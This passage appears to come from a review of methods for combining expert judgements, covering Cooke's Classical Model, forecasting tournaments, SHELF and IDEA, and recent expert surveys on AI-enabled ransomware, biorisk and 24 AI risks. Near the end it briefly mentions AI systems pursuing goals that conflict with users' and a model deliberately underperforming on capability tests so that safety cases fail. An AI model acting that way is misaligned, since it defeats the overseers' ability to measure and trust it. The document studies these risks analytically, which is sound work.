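| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The performance weights are again scored on the same questions used to set them, so the table's low scores for equal weights are more informative. On three of the seven subjects, the equally weighted distribution had a calibration score of 0.001 or less. Cooke and Goossens tell sponsors that there is no scientific objection to equal weights if their calibration is acceptable. By that standard, the joint study should not have used equal weights for dry surfaces or rain.

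For dry surfaces, the calibration questions were about measured settling speeds, though not for exactly the combinations of particle size, wind speed and surface that the study needed. Thirteen of the 14 true values were above the equally weighted median. If the median had been right and the questions independent, the probability of 13 or more falling above it would have been less than one in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because settling speeds have causes in common, but the panel as a whole evidently underestimated how fast particles settle. Performance weighting avoided this problem by giving all the weight to one expert.

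Neither set of weights worked for transfer through soil. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the questions and answers without finding a satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to bad luck and a panel of only four experts. The table also has no row for late health effects, mainly cancers, which many people would consider the most important consequence of an accident.

Another difficulty arose in the soil and food-chain work, where the programs' inputs included coefficients for the rate at which radioactive material moves from one part of the environment to another. Even the institutes that maintained the models could not provide an expert able to say how uncertain these coefficients were. The analysts therefore asked experts about quantities that someone could in principle measure and that the model would calculate from the coefficients. They then searched for distributions of the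 coefficients that would reproduce the experts' answers, a technique called probabilistic inversion. Experts can answer these questions, but the resulting distributions depend on the model as well as on the experts.

The joint study was an institutional success, since two regulators sponsored it and planned to use its distributions in their own programs. Its official combinations of expert judgments had mixed results on the calibration questions. Its main predictions concern accidents that have not happened, so they are unlikely to be fully checked.

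### Foodborne disease

Public-health agencies need to know how much illness comes from food, and from which foods, but most people who get food poisoning never find out what caused it. Cooke's list of the method's applications includes the World Health Organization's estimates of the global burden of foodborne disease and a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on illness spread through food and water. The method suits this field because inspectors constantly test food and publish the counts, so analysts can find questions with known answers that are close to the experts' daily work. One question in the American study, for example, was about salmonella in ground beef.

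The scores are available for two smaller panels on Campylobacter, a bacterium in chicken that is a common cause of food poisoning. The analysts wanted inputs for a model of how the bacterium spreads in processing plants. Twelve experts in the Netherlands and six in Greece each assessed 98 quantities, ten of which were calibration questions. In Cooke and Goossens's results, the optimised cut-off gave all the weight to one expert in each country.

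| Panel | Calibration, performance weights | Calibration, equal weights | Information, performance weights | Information, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| Greece | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Equal weighting was adequately calibrated in both countries, so a cautious agency could have used it. On the Dutch panel, though, it produced a distribution so uninformative that it was close to uniform over the whole range of the experts' answers. The single expert gave much narrower ranges that fitted the ten known answers well. The agency had to decide whether that expert's performance on ten questions was enough reason to disregard eleven colleagues on the other 88 quantities.

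### A death toll and a disputed virus

The choice of weights made a much larger difference in a Harvard study that estimated deaths for Kuwait's reparations claim after the first Gulf War. The six experts' best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874 deaths. Aspinall reports that equal weights gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range from 18 to 400, while performance weights gave 35, with a range from 16 to 54. Four of the six experts' best estimates lie outside the performance-weighted range.

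Cooke and Goossens's database contains a six-expert panel on fine-particle air pollution that appears to be the same one. On its 12 calibration questions, equal weights scored 0.65 for calibration and performance weights 0.58. One combination's range was ten times as wide as the other's, but the two were about equally well calibrated, so the calibration questions gave no strong reason to think the wider range was wrong. A claimant or a defendant could reasonably have objected to either figure, and no later observation could settle the matter. The UN commission that judged the claim rejected the evidence on the grounds that expert opinion was "not actual data".

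A Canadian-led project on blood safety is a rare medical case in which later research settled the main question. In 2009 researchers reported finding a mouse-related virus, XMRV, in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, and health authorities worried that it might spread through donated blood. An international panel answered 17 calibration questions, two of which the organisers dropped because their wording was ambiguous. The panel's weighted estimates of the virus's prevalence were one person in 279 in the United States and one in 334 in Canada, with a range from one in 12 to one in 305,500. It also estimated that 93% of infected people had no symptoms. Aspinall reports that the group considered its prevalence figures "reasonable".

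Later work traced the virus to laboratory contamination, and the journal *Science* retracted the 2009 paper in December 2011. As far as anyone knows, XMRV was not circulating in people. The experts had all relied on the same misleading laboratory results, and no weighting of their answers could correct for that. The questions may have added to the error, because asking what share of infected people have no symptoms assumes that some people are infected. Aspinall lists the case as one in which the person running the elicitation had not fully understood the context of the problem.

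### What made the method workable

The successful applications concerned physical or biological processes that change slowly enough for past measurements to remain relevant. A panel's judgements also don't affect how magma, settling dust or bacteria on a production line behave. Even so, Aspinall and Wadge consider a volcanic risk assessment valid only until the next significant event, after which the experts have to meet again. The Montserrat committee could keep its assessments current because it had a standing membership, a fixed method and new data from an observatory. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that there may be no predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, which is a concern for any panel on the misuse of AI.

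The method also needs someone to be already collecting data that experts can estimate before they see it, as fisheries agencies, food inspectors and weather stations do. The experts must also have some insight into the data. In an early study for the European Space Agency, the calibration questions asked how many tracked pieces of debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens consider these questions unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

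Finally, the sponsor has to accept that some experts will count for more than others. Cooke and Goossens say that experts overwhelmingly support being scored, and that objections come more often from sponsors. They ask how a respected specialist can get zero weight, or how one person can get all of it. The nuclear regulators avoided the issue by choosing equal weights in advance.

Other sponsors have negotiated a compromise. For a British study of how old dams erode from within, the sponsors agreed that all eleven engineers should keep some weight and that the highest weight should be no more than about 100 times the lowest. Aspinall also tried a stricter rule that kept only the top six. Most results changed little, though on one question the two rules gave medians of 987 and 1,470. The sponsors chose the stricter rule after a check showed that no single engineer dominated the result. Such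 compromises make unequal weights acceptable to the people who have to use the estimates, but the weights no longer come from the test alone. If sponsors see the results before settling the rule, they can choose a rule for the answer it gives, which committing to a method in advance was meant to prevent.

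## Forecasting tournaments and direct comparisons of methods

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events before the outcomes are known, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. This lets researchers test a weighting rule on the questions it was meant for, which is rarely possible with Classical Model panels. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the best-studied tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project beat four other university teams at forecasting hundreds of political, economic and military questions, such as whether Turkey would free the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013.

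### Track records as weights

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts. For its main crowd, the project first kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question. It then gave more weight to people with better past scores, which mattered most, and to people who updated their forecasts often. Time spent on the site and scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge also counted. The most accurate forecaster in the main crowd got about 16 times the weight of the median one. This weighting is less concentrated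 than that produced by the Classical Model's optimised cut-off, which often gives all the weight to one or two experts.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) lists the frequency and size of forecasters' updates among the best predictors of their skill, apart from accuracy itself.

The last step was to push the weighted average, p, away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing:

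p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1.5, the value for the main crowd, an average of 70% becomes 78% and an average of 5% becomes 1.2%.

Average forecasts are extremized because forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say 84%. If they had both found the same evidence, 70% would be right. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats these cases as two unrealistic extremes, with real groups in between. It adds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, the generalists the project picked for their accuracy, often needs little or no extremizing. The team members had probably already shared most of what they knew.

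### Gains over a simple mean

The tournament's fourth season offers a fair test, because the researchers had set the method's parameters using the first three. These are the average Brier scores on its 136 questions:

| Crowd | Simple mean | Full method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 | 11% |
| 139 superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 | 6% |

The full method includes all three steps, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the track-record weights. The same problem affects an earlier experiment with more than 2,400 forecasters and 261 events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that a prediction market, in which people bet on events and the price serves as the probability, beat the simple mean of other people's forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by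 past performance and recalibrated the result.

Choosing better forecasters helped more than weighting them. The simple mean of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 0.166, while the most elaborate method of combining the ordinary crowd's forecasts scored 0.203 (lower is better). Even when Atanasov and colleagues used only two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people, the simple mean scored an average of 0.176.

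Selecting the best forecasters is a form of performance weighting that gives most people zero weight, but it requires a large pool and a long record. The project promoted the top 2% of each group to superforecaster status, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that it ranked forecasters over seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions. Superforecasters also worked alongside each other and attended workshops, which may account for some of their advantage.

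The superforecasters' combined forecasts were better than the ordinary crowd's at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, but about equally well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.009 against 0.008. This is a small problem for the Classical Model, whose weights depend mainly on calibration, although individual forecasters may have differed in calibration more than the combined forecasts did.

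*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each person's contribution relative to the group and uses only those who contribute positively. This method beat unweighted models with 1,233 judges and almost 200 events. It also partly answers the objection that the Classical Model scores each expert separately and ignores how much they overlap.

### COVID-19 and inflation

Performance weights did less well when forecasters had short or patchy records. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers on two forecasting sites to predict weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, from January to June 2021. They combined these predictions with forecasts from 46 computer models. They set the performance weights by searching for those that would have given the smallest errors in earlier months.

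Many forecasts were missing, especially from people, who had skipped an average of 71% of them by the deadline for the computer models. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. One rule included only forecasters who had answered the current survey in full, and another included anyone who had ever answered a survey. The table compares performance weights with equal weights under each rule.

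| Target | Forecasts combined | Current forecasters only | Anyone who had ever answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Computer models | Similar | Better |
| Cases | People | Similar | Better |
| Cases | Both | Similar | Worse |
| Deaths | Computer models | Better | Worse |
| Deaths | People | Worse | Better |
| Deaths | Both | Similar | Better |

For deaths, changing the rule for missing forecasts reversed the result for both computer models and people. It's hard to see a pattern that an analyst could have used in advance. McAndrew and colleagues call the work exploratory because it covered only 12 targets, and say it is still unclear which weights to use when combining people with models. Even in the last month, the program set weights for dozens of forecasters from at most ten earlier results.

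Economists have longer records, but equal weights are still hard to beat. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) used year-ahead forecasts of euro-area inflation from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They took the 16 forecasters with the most complete records, used the first 42 quarters for training and tested several methods on the next 57. Weighting forecasters in inverse proportion to their recent mean squared error made the typical error 13% larger than weighting them equally.

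A more complex Bayesian method made it 7% to 8% smaller. When a forecaster skips a quarter, this method estimates the missing forecast from the others instead of dropping that person and redistributing their weight. It also adds a constant that changes over time, which can correct an error that all the forecasters share, something no linear pool can do. The gains came mostly during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and in the middle of the test period the method's distributions sometimes did worse than equal weights. Johnson and colleagues show that past data can improve on a simple average, but their results are evidence against the simplest way of turning past errors into weights.

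### SHELF and IDEA

All these methods combine answers by formula. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, the experts themselves agree on one distribution, with a facilitator's help. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests, expertise and the evidence they are relying on. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median, and lower and upper quartiles. The facilitator fits a distribution to each set of answers, shows the distributions to the group and starts a discussion.

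Experts who disagree may never come to share the same personal beliefs, so in SHELF the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator then explains what the agreed distribution implies, and the group can revise the distribution.

Discussion can reveal that an expert has misread a question, which a formula for combining estimates can't do, but it can also let a forceful person dominate or make everyone too confident. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is designed to keep the benefit of discussion without requiring agreement. Experts first research the question and answer alone, giving a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers, discuss the reasons for their differences and give a second, anonymous estimate. The analyst averages the second estimates,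 with equal or performance weights. Panellists in a Delphi study also see each other's answers and estimate again, but with less open discussion. A panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks has used IDEA.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested IDEA in the IARPA tournament, with 150 participants in groups of about ten, and reported the results in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Most participants had better average Brier scores after discussion. No control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time. Participants also narrowed their ranges after discussion, but those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated.

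Hanea and colleagues had enough data to try the Classical Model's weights in only one year, and they applied them to a single group of the previous year's best performers. The weights gave slightly better Brier scores than equal weights. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they used to calculate them, so this is very weak evidence for performance weights.

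### SHELF against the Classical Model

Williams and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct comparison of SHELF with the Classical Model. Three specialists who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease answered ten calibration questions about the disease and its diagnosis, first alone and later as a SHELF group. The researchers tested the Classical Model's weights with the leave-one-out design, which Cooke considers biased against such weights.

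| Source | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF came first on two of the three scores, and the Classical Model came first on the other. Equal weights came last of the three methods on two scores, though on the quadratic score they were level with the Classical Model.

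The order of the two rounds favoured SHELF. By the time the group met, the experts had already thought about every question, and they could see the earlier answers and ask the facilitators what a question meant. On two questions, they moved closer to the truth after reconsidering the time period in the wording. The Classical Model used only the first, unaided answers. A fairer design would also apply the Classical Model's weights to the private answers experts give after discussion, or assign separate panels to the two methods.

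The weights also depended heavily on a few questions. Expert 1 got no weight, mainly because of four questions that asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, Expert 1 would have received 45%, the most of anyone. Expert 1 may have been unfamiliar with the scale, since their views moved closer to the others' once the group discussed those questions. When a formula sets the weights, a misunderstanding like this affects the results for every target question, but a short discussion can correct it.

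The formulas printed in the paper also differ slightly from the Classical Model's. They base the chi-squared test on the number of questions instead of the number of bins, and they define the information score as the distance between expected and observed shares, which measures poor calibration. If the researchers calculated the weights this way, they tested a different method. Even with the correct formulas, three experts and ten questions are too few to establish which protocol is better. The study does show that discussion can correct experts' errors, whereas weighting would only reduce the influence of the experts who made them.

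### Why tournament results may not carry over

Tournament organisers can measure skill over a hundred or more questions, while a Classical Model panel usually has ten or twenty. Even a long record predicts later performance only moderately well. Among ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between their ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the next. These figures exclude people promoted to superforecaster, which probably lowers the correlations. If ranks based on 100 questions each had a correlation of 0.4, ranks based on ten would have a correlation of only about 0.06, according to the Spearman–Brown formula for shortening a test.

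That figure is too pessimistic for most expert panels. Tournament forecasters had training and regular feedback, whereas panels often include someone so overconfident that ten questions are enough to reveal it. Panels mostly ask about quantities, which makes calibration easier to test because every question uses the same four bins. Event probabilities vary from question to question, and 20 forecasts spread over ten probability bins average only two per bin.

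Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that measuring skill reliably takes far more calibration questions for event probabilities than for quantiles. They tried substitutes for calibration questions, such as giving more weight to people who gave narrower ranges, offered more reasons or did better on a quiz. Most of their methods beat the simple average, but most performed about as well as one another.

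Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within 82 days, and forecasters could revise their answers whenever news arrived. Much of their skill may lie in following events closely, which experts on a panel cannot show if they answer only once, in an afternoon. The analyst of such a panel also cannot weight experts by how often they update.

Extremizing is the riskiest part to borrow. The project chose its exponent to suit short-term political questions, and the same exponent would cut a 1% estimate of catastrophe to 0.1%. Some researchers have proposed pushing estimates away from the base rate, which is how often such events normally happen, instead of away from 50%. If the base rate were 0.1%, that would raise the 1% estimate. But Hanea and colleagues note that the base rate is usually unknown, so for a rare event an analyst may not know whether to raise or lower the average.

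## Surveys and panels on AI failure and misuse

Three recent studies collected estimates of AI-related harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI asked cybersecurity specialists how AI would change the damage from ransomware. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey on the risk of a human-caused epidemic and how much AI adds to it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts about 24 kinds of risk, including unintended failures.

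| Study | Panel | Subject | Format | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | 9 cybersecurity experts | One ransomware scenario | Two rounds with a discussion in between | Equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 22 superforecasters | Epidemics caused by people | Survey | Median of each group |
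| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, of whom 34 to 163 rated each risk | 24 AI risks | Three-round Delphi study | Mean of the experts' distributions |

All three rules treat the members of a group alike, whatever their record of accuracy.

### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join a panel. The researchers had modeled nine types of cyberattack, but the panel worked on only one, in which moderately capable criminals attack small businesses. The researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other eight.

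The ransomware model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers first used incident reports and industry data to estimate each factor for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI, and a specialist reviewed the estimates. The panel then estimated how the factors would change as AI became more capable.

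The researchers used tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks to describe AI systems that may not exist yet. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five. For each task, the experts imagined an AI that could reliably do that task and all the easier ones, but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated each factor's value if criminals had unrestricted access to that AI. With ten factors and five capability levels, each expert had 50 estimates to make.

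Each estimate consisted of four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the first two. That made 200 numbers a round, plus written reasons. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the online discussion between the two rounds. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say that one such model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. This may help explain why 34 of the 43 experts did not take part, and why the panel covered only one scenario.

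To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a distribution to each estimate and ran a simulation. In each of many iterations, the simulation picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Every expert was equally likely to be picked, so the result was an equally weighted linear pool of the nine experts' distributions for total risk.

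Using one expert's values for the whole calculation keeps that expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attackers and their success rate, while another thinks it will multiply both by five. Total risk rises 4-fold under the first expert's estimates and 25-fold under the second's, for an average of 14.5. If the program drew each factor from a randomly chosen expert, half of its draws would combine a doubling with a fivefold increase, which neither expert expects, and the average would be about 12.

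Performance weights would be easy to add to this program, which would only have to pick some experts more often than others. If it picked the first expert three times as often as the second, the average increase would be about 9-fold. If it picked the second three times as often as the first, the average increase would be almost 20-fold.

### Where the nine disagreed

The experts' estimates varied much more for numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than for probabilities. They also disagreed more about these quantities when the AI was assumed to be more capable. Murray and colleagues note that part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

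The combined distribution was so skewed that its mean exceeded the 75th percentile of the simulated values. A minority of very high draws determines such a mean, so it matters a great deal who gave the high estimates. If eight of nine experts expected risk to double and the ninth expected it to rise 100-fold, the equally weighted average would be almost 13-fold. Knowing whether the ninth expert tends to exaggerate would be more useful than recruiting several more people who expect risk to double.

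A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline without AI, and the researchers suspect the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability. Either could be a considered opinion, since a factor might not depend on AI at all. Nobody knows the right answers, so it is impossible to tell from the estimates alone whether these were mistakes.

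Murray and colleagues did test one expert directly, at the earlier stage of reviewing baseline figures. In the methodology paper, they describe changing three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he disputed all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and spotting planted errors is easier than producing accurate probabilities.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and warn that the method handles extreme losses poorly. The experts estimated their uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks, so the model may miss rare attacks that cause most of the harm. It also doesn't give the probability that a single incident will cost more than $1 billion. A different panel might have given quite different numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that groups of human experts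 diverge on such questions, which makes any one group's answers an uncertain standard.

### Agreement with the group is not calibration

Murray and colleagues looked for signs that the experts were over- or underconfident. For each estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's mean. They calculated the rank correlation between the two for each expert. A correlation close to 1 means that an expert's ranges get steadily wider as their best guesses move away from the group's mean. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

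This measure is based on the idea that an expert who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues has some reason to doubt herself. Murray and colleagues call it coherence to consensus and say it is not calibration against the truth, because the whole panel could be wrong.

Suppose the panel's average estimate of a success rate is 20% and the true rate is 60%. An expert who estimates 58%, with a range from 50% to 65%, lowers her coherence score because she is confident and far from the group, although her range contains the true rate. A colleague who estimates 21%, with a range from 18% to 24%, raises his score because he is close to the group, although his estimate is far too low.

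A rank correlation also does not depend on how wide the ranges are in absolute terms. If an expert shrank every range to a tenth of its width, the order from narrowest to widest would stay the same, and so would her coherence score, but her ranges might then miss nearly all the true values. A well-calibrated expert could also score close to zero, for example because she was about equally uncertain on every question.

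Coherence scores would make poor weights because they would reward experts for deferring to the group. Deference is least helpful when the group's members share an error, as those of the blood-safety panel did about XMRV.

Other uses of the word "calibration" in AI risk work can also mislead. SaferAI gave its experts "simple calibration exercises", but as training for those not used to estimating probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a framework with a "recalibration" step, adapted from the Delphi technique, to reduce extreme differences between assessors. Comparing evidence and assumptions may well improve the assessors' estimates, but they could also converge on a wrong answer.

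### Epidemics with and without AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then said how their answer would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities, and with various safeguards in place. Of the 46 experts, 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. These are some of the experts' median answers:

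| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

For a single event, the equally weighted linear pool is the mean of the experts' probabilities, which can differ greatly from the median. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 2% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.5%. If the last expert says 50% instead, the median stays the same and the mean rises to 10.5%. The median protects the result from one extreme answer, but it would also ignore an expert who had noticed something the others missed. For rare events, choosing between the median and the mean can matter as much as choosing the weights.

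The first two rows of the table are also connected. Let q be a forecaster's probability that AI will pass the virology test by early 2026, the date that the question specified, and r the risk if it does not. Her overall risk should then be

q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r = 0.3%

Even if r is zero, q cannot be more than 20%. A forecaster who gave both median answers must therefore have thought it unlikely that AI would pass so soon. The two medians may have come from different people, so the group need not satisfy the equation. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that AI had already passed, although its median respondent had expected this only after 2030. The 0.3% baseline therefore relied partly on an outdated picture of AI, and 1.5% is the better guide to what these experts would have said if they had known this.

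The result for 2028 will provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right, because a year without such an epidemic would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.01.

The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute had invited them because of their results in geopolitical tournaments, so this study came closest of the three to choosing people by tested accuracy. Their agreement with the experts is mildly reassuring. Still, a good record on elections and wars is only indirect evidence that someone can estimate the risk of engineered epidemics, and both groups may have been persuaded by the same arguments.

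Researchers at GovAI have made similar conditional estimates. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti and John Halstead start from a hypothetical test result, such as a 10-point rise in the share of science students who could complete a dangerous laboratory task, and estimate how much the probability of a catastrophe would increase. One of the GovAI reports is about AI-enabled computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another.

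Worm damage is hard to estimate because a single outbreak can cause more damage than many quiet years combined. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of $4 billion for the WannaCry attack, which spread without modern AI. A worm can therefore pass the $1 billion threshold without AI, so an analyst has to ask how much AI adds to the existing risk.

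### 24 risks and 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study from September to November 2025. They recruited people who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to the field. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, and again assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers then averaged the experts' distributions, which is an equally weighted linear pool.

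Without new efforts, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
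| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals show how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far it is from the truth.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose specialists over proven forecasters because they thought generalists could not distinguish between 24 technical risks. They warn that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried, and each expert rated the subjects that probably worried them most.

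The definition of catastrophe is also a problem. It includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harms such as a global loss of privacy, and experts may have had different outcomes in mind. The scale describes the financial level as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is small by that standard. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, the estimate that Anterola and colleagues adopt, AI would need to account for only 4% of that to cause $100 billion of losses over five years. An expert who added up losses this way could reasonably give a probability well above 21%, while one who imagined a collapse might say 1%. The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

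Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This standard is loose because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreement, and few regulators would treat those probabilities alike.

Readers also cannot add up the probabilities of the 24 risks to get the chance that at least one occurs. With 18 catastrophes that each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The experts did not estimate this overall probability, and many of the risks overlap.

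### Accidental failures

The Delphi study covers accidents as well as misuse. Its list of risks includes AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with their users' goals, systems that perform unreliably, and groups of AI agents whose interactions cause failures that no agent would have caused alone. For conflicting goals, the average probability of catastrophe was about 17% without new efforts and 9% with them. The highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, combines misuse, conflicting goals and other failures by design, so its 21.5% cannot be divided between accidents and misuse.

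Of this panel's 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in unreliable systems and 125 in conflicting goals, both sources of accidents, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. But the two panels that examined one danger in detail, on ransomware and epidemics, both concerned harm that people cause. These are too few studies to show whether researchers generally study accidents less than misuse.

Misuse suits the usual form of risk model because people caused the same kinds of harm before AI, which gives analysts a baseline. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect their approach to work for loss of control over AI systems too, but they note that a baseline applies differently there. Without AI there are no AI accidents, so experts have to estimate the absolute size of the risk rather than how much AI increases it.

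Everyday accidents may nevertheless be easier for a panel to estimate than misuse. If a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and make a serious error in one task in 100,000, and a human reviewer misses one error in ten, the company should expect ten uncaught errors a year. It can count its tasks and many of its errors. Criminals do not publish their failed attempts, and this missing information is one of the main gaps in SaferAI's baseline data. Accident panels could have more questions with known answers, although counting ordinary errors may not help much in estimating the probability of an unprecedented error.

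### Confidence in safety cases

Some developers are starting to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone has to judge how confident to be in each claim, and several researchers have proposed expressing this confidence as a probability.

Confidence in a safety case falls quickly as claims accumulate. If the case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% probability of being true, the argument has about a 60% chance of holding. If the claims are related in some unknown way, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. To guarantee 99% confidence in the conclusion however the claims are related, their probabilities of being false must add up to no more than 1%, an average of 0.1% per claim.

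The claims in an AI safety case often share a weakness. If developers fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every claim that relies on capability tests is affected. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to dominate risk models once analysts include it.

A Delphi study can be used to set the probabilities for individual claims. Steve Barrett, who also worked on SaferAI's models, tried this with several colleagues, but their panellists were language models prompted with 50 professional profiles. A human expert's claim to be 99.9% sure would be hard to test. If the claims an expert was 99.9% sure of were true only 99% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 of them in a row were all true.

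### Looking for a panel that tested its experts

None of the panels above gave more weight to participants who answered calibration questions well, and a search of preprints found no human panel on AI risk that did. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) does use the Classical Model's weights, but to combine language models' answers to benchmark questions.

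SaferAI's researchers want to compare their estimates with real results. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of uplift studies before the results are known, which they consider probably the least noisy check available. They also suggest using security companies' attack data, but AI and attack patterns are changing together, so it would be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of capability. The researchers could also use either check to score individual experts, provided they kept each person's prediction.

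The closest example with human experts comes from cybersecurity research that doesn't involve AI. Redondo and colleagues designed a system that warns a company when its suppliers' security problems put it at risk. They scored security experts with the Classical Model, using questions such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year. They then averaged the experts' probabilities that particular warning signs would lead to a harmful attack, weighting the experts by their scores.

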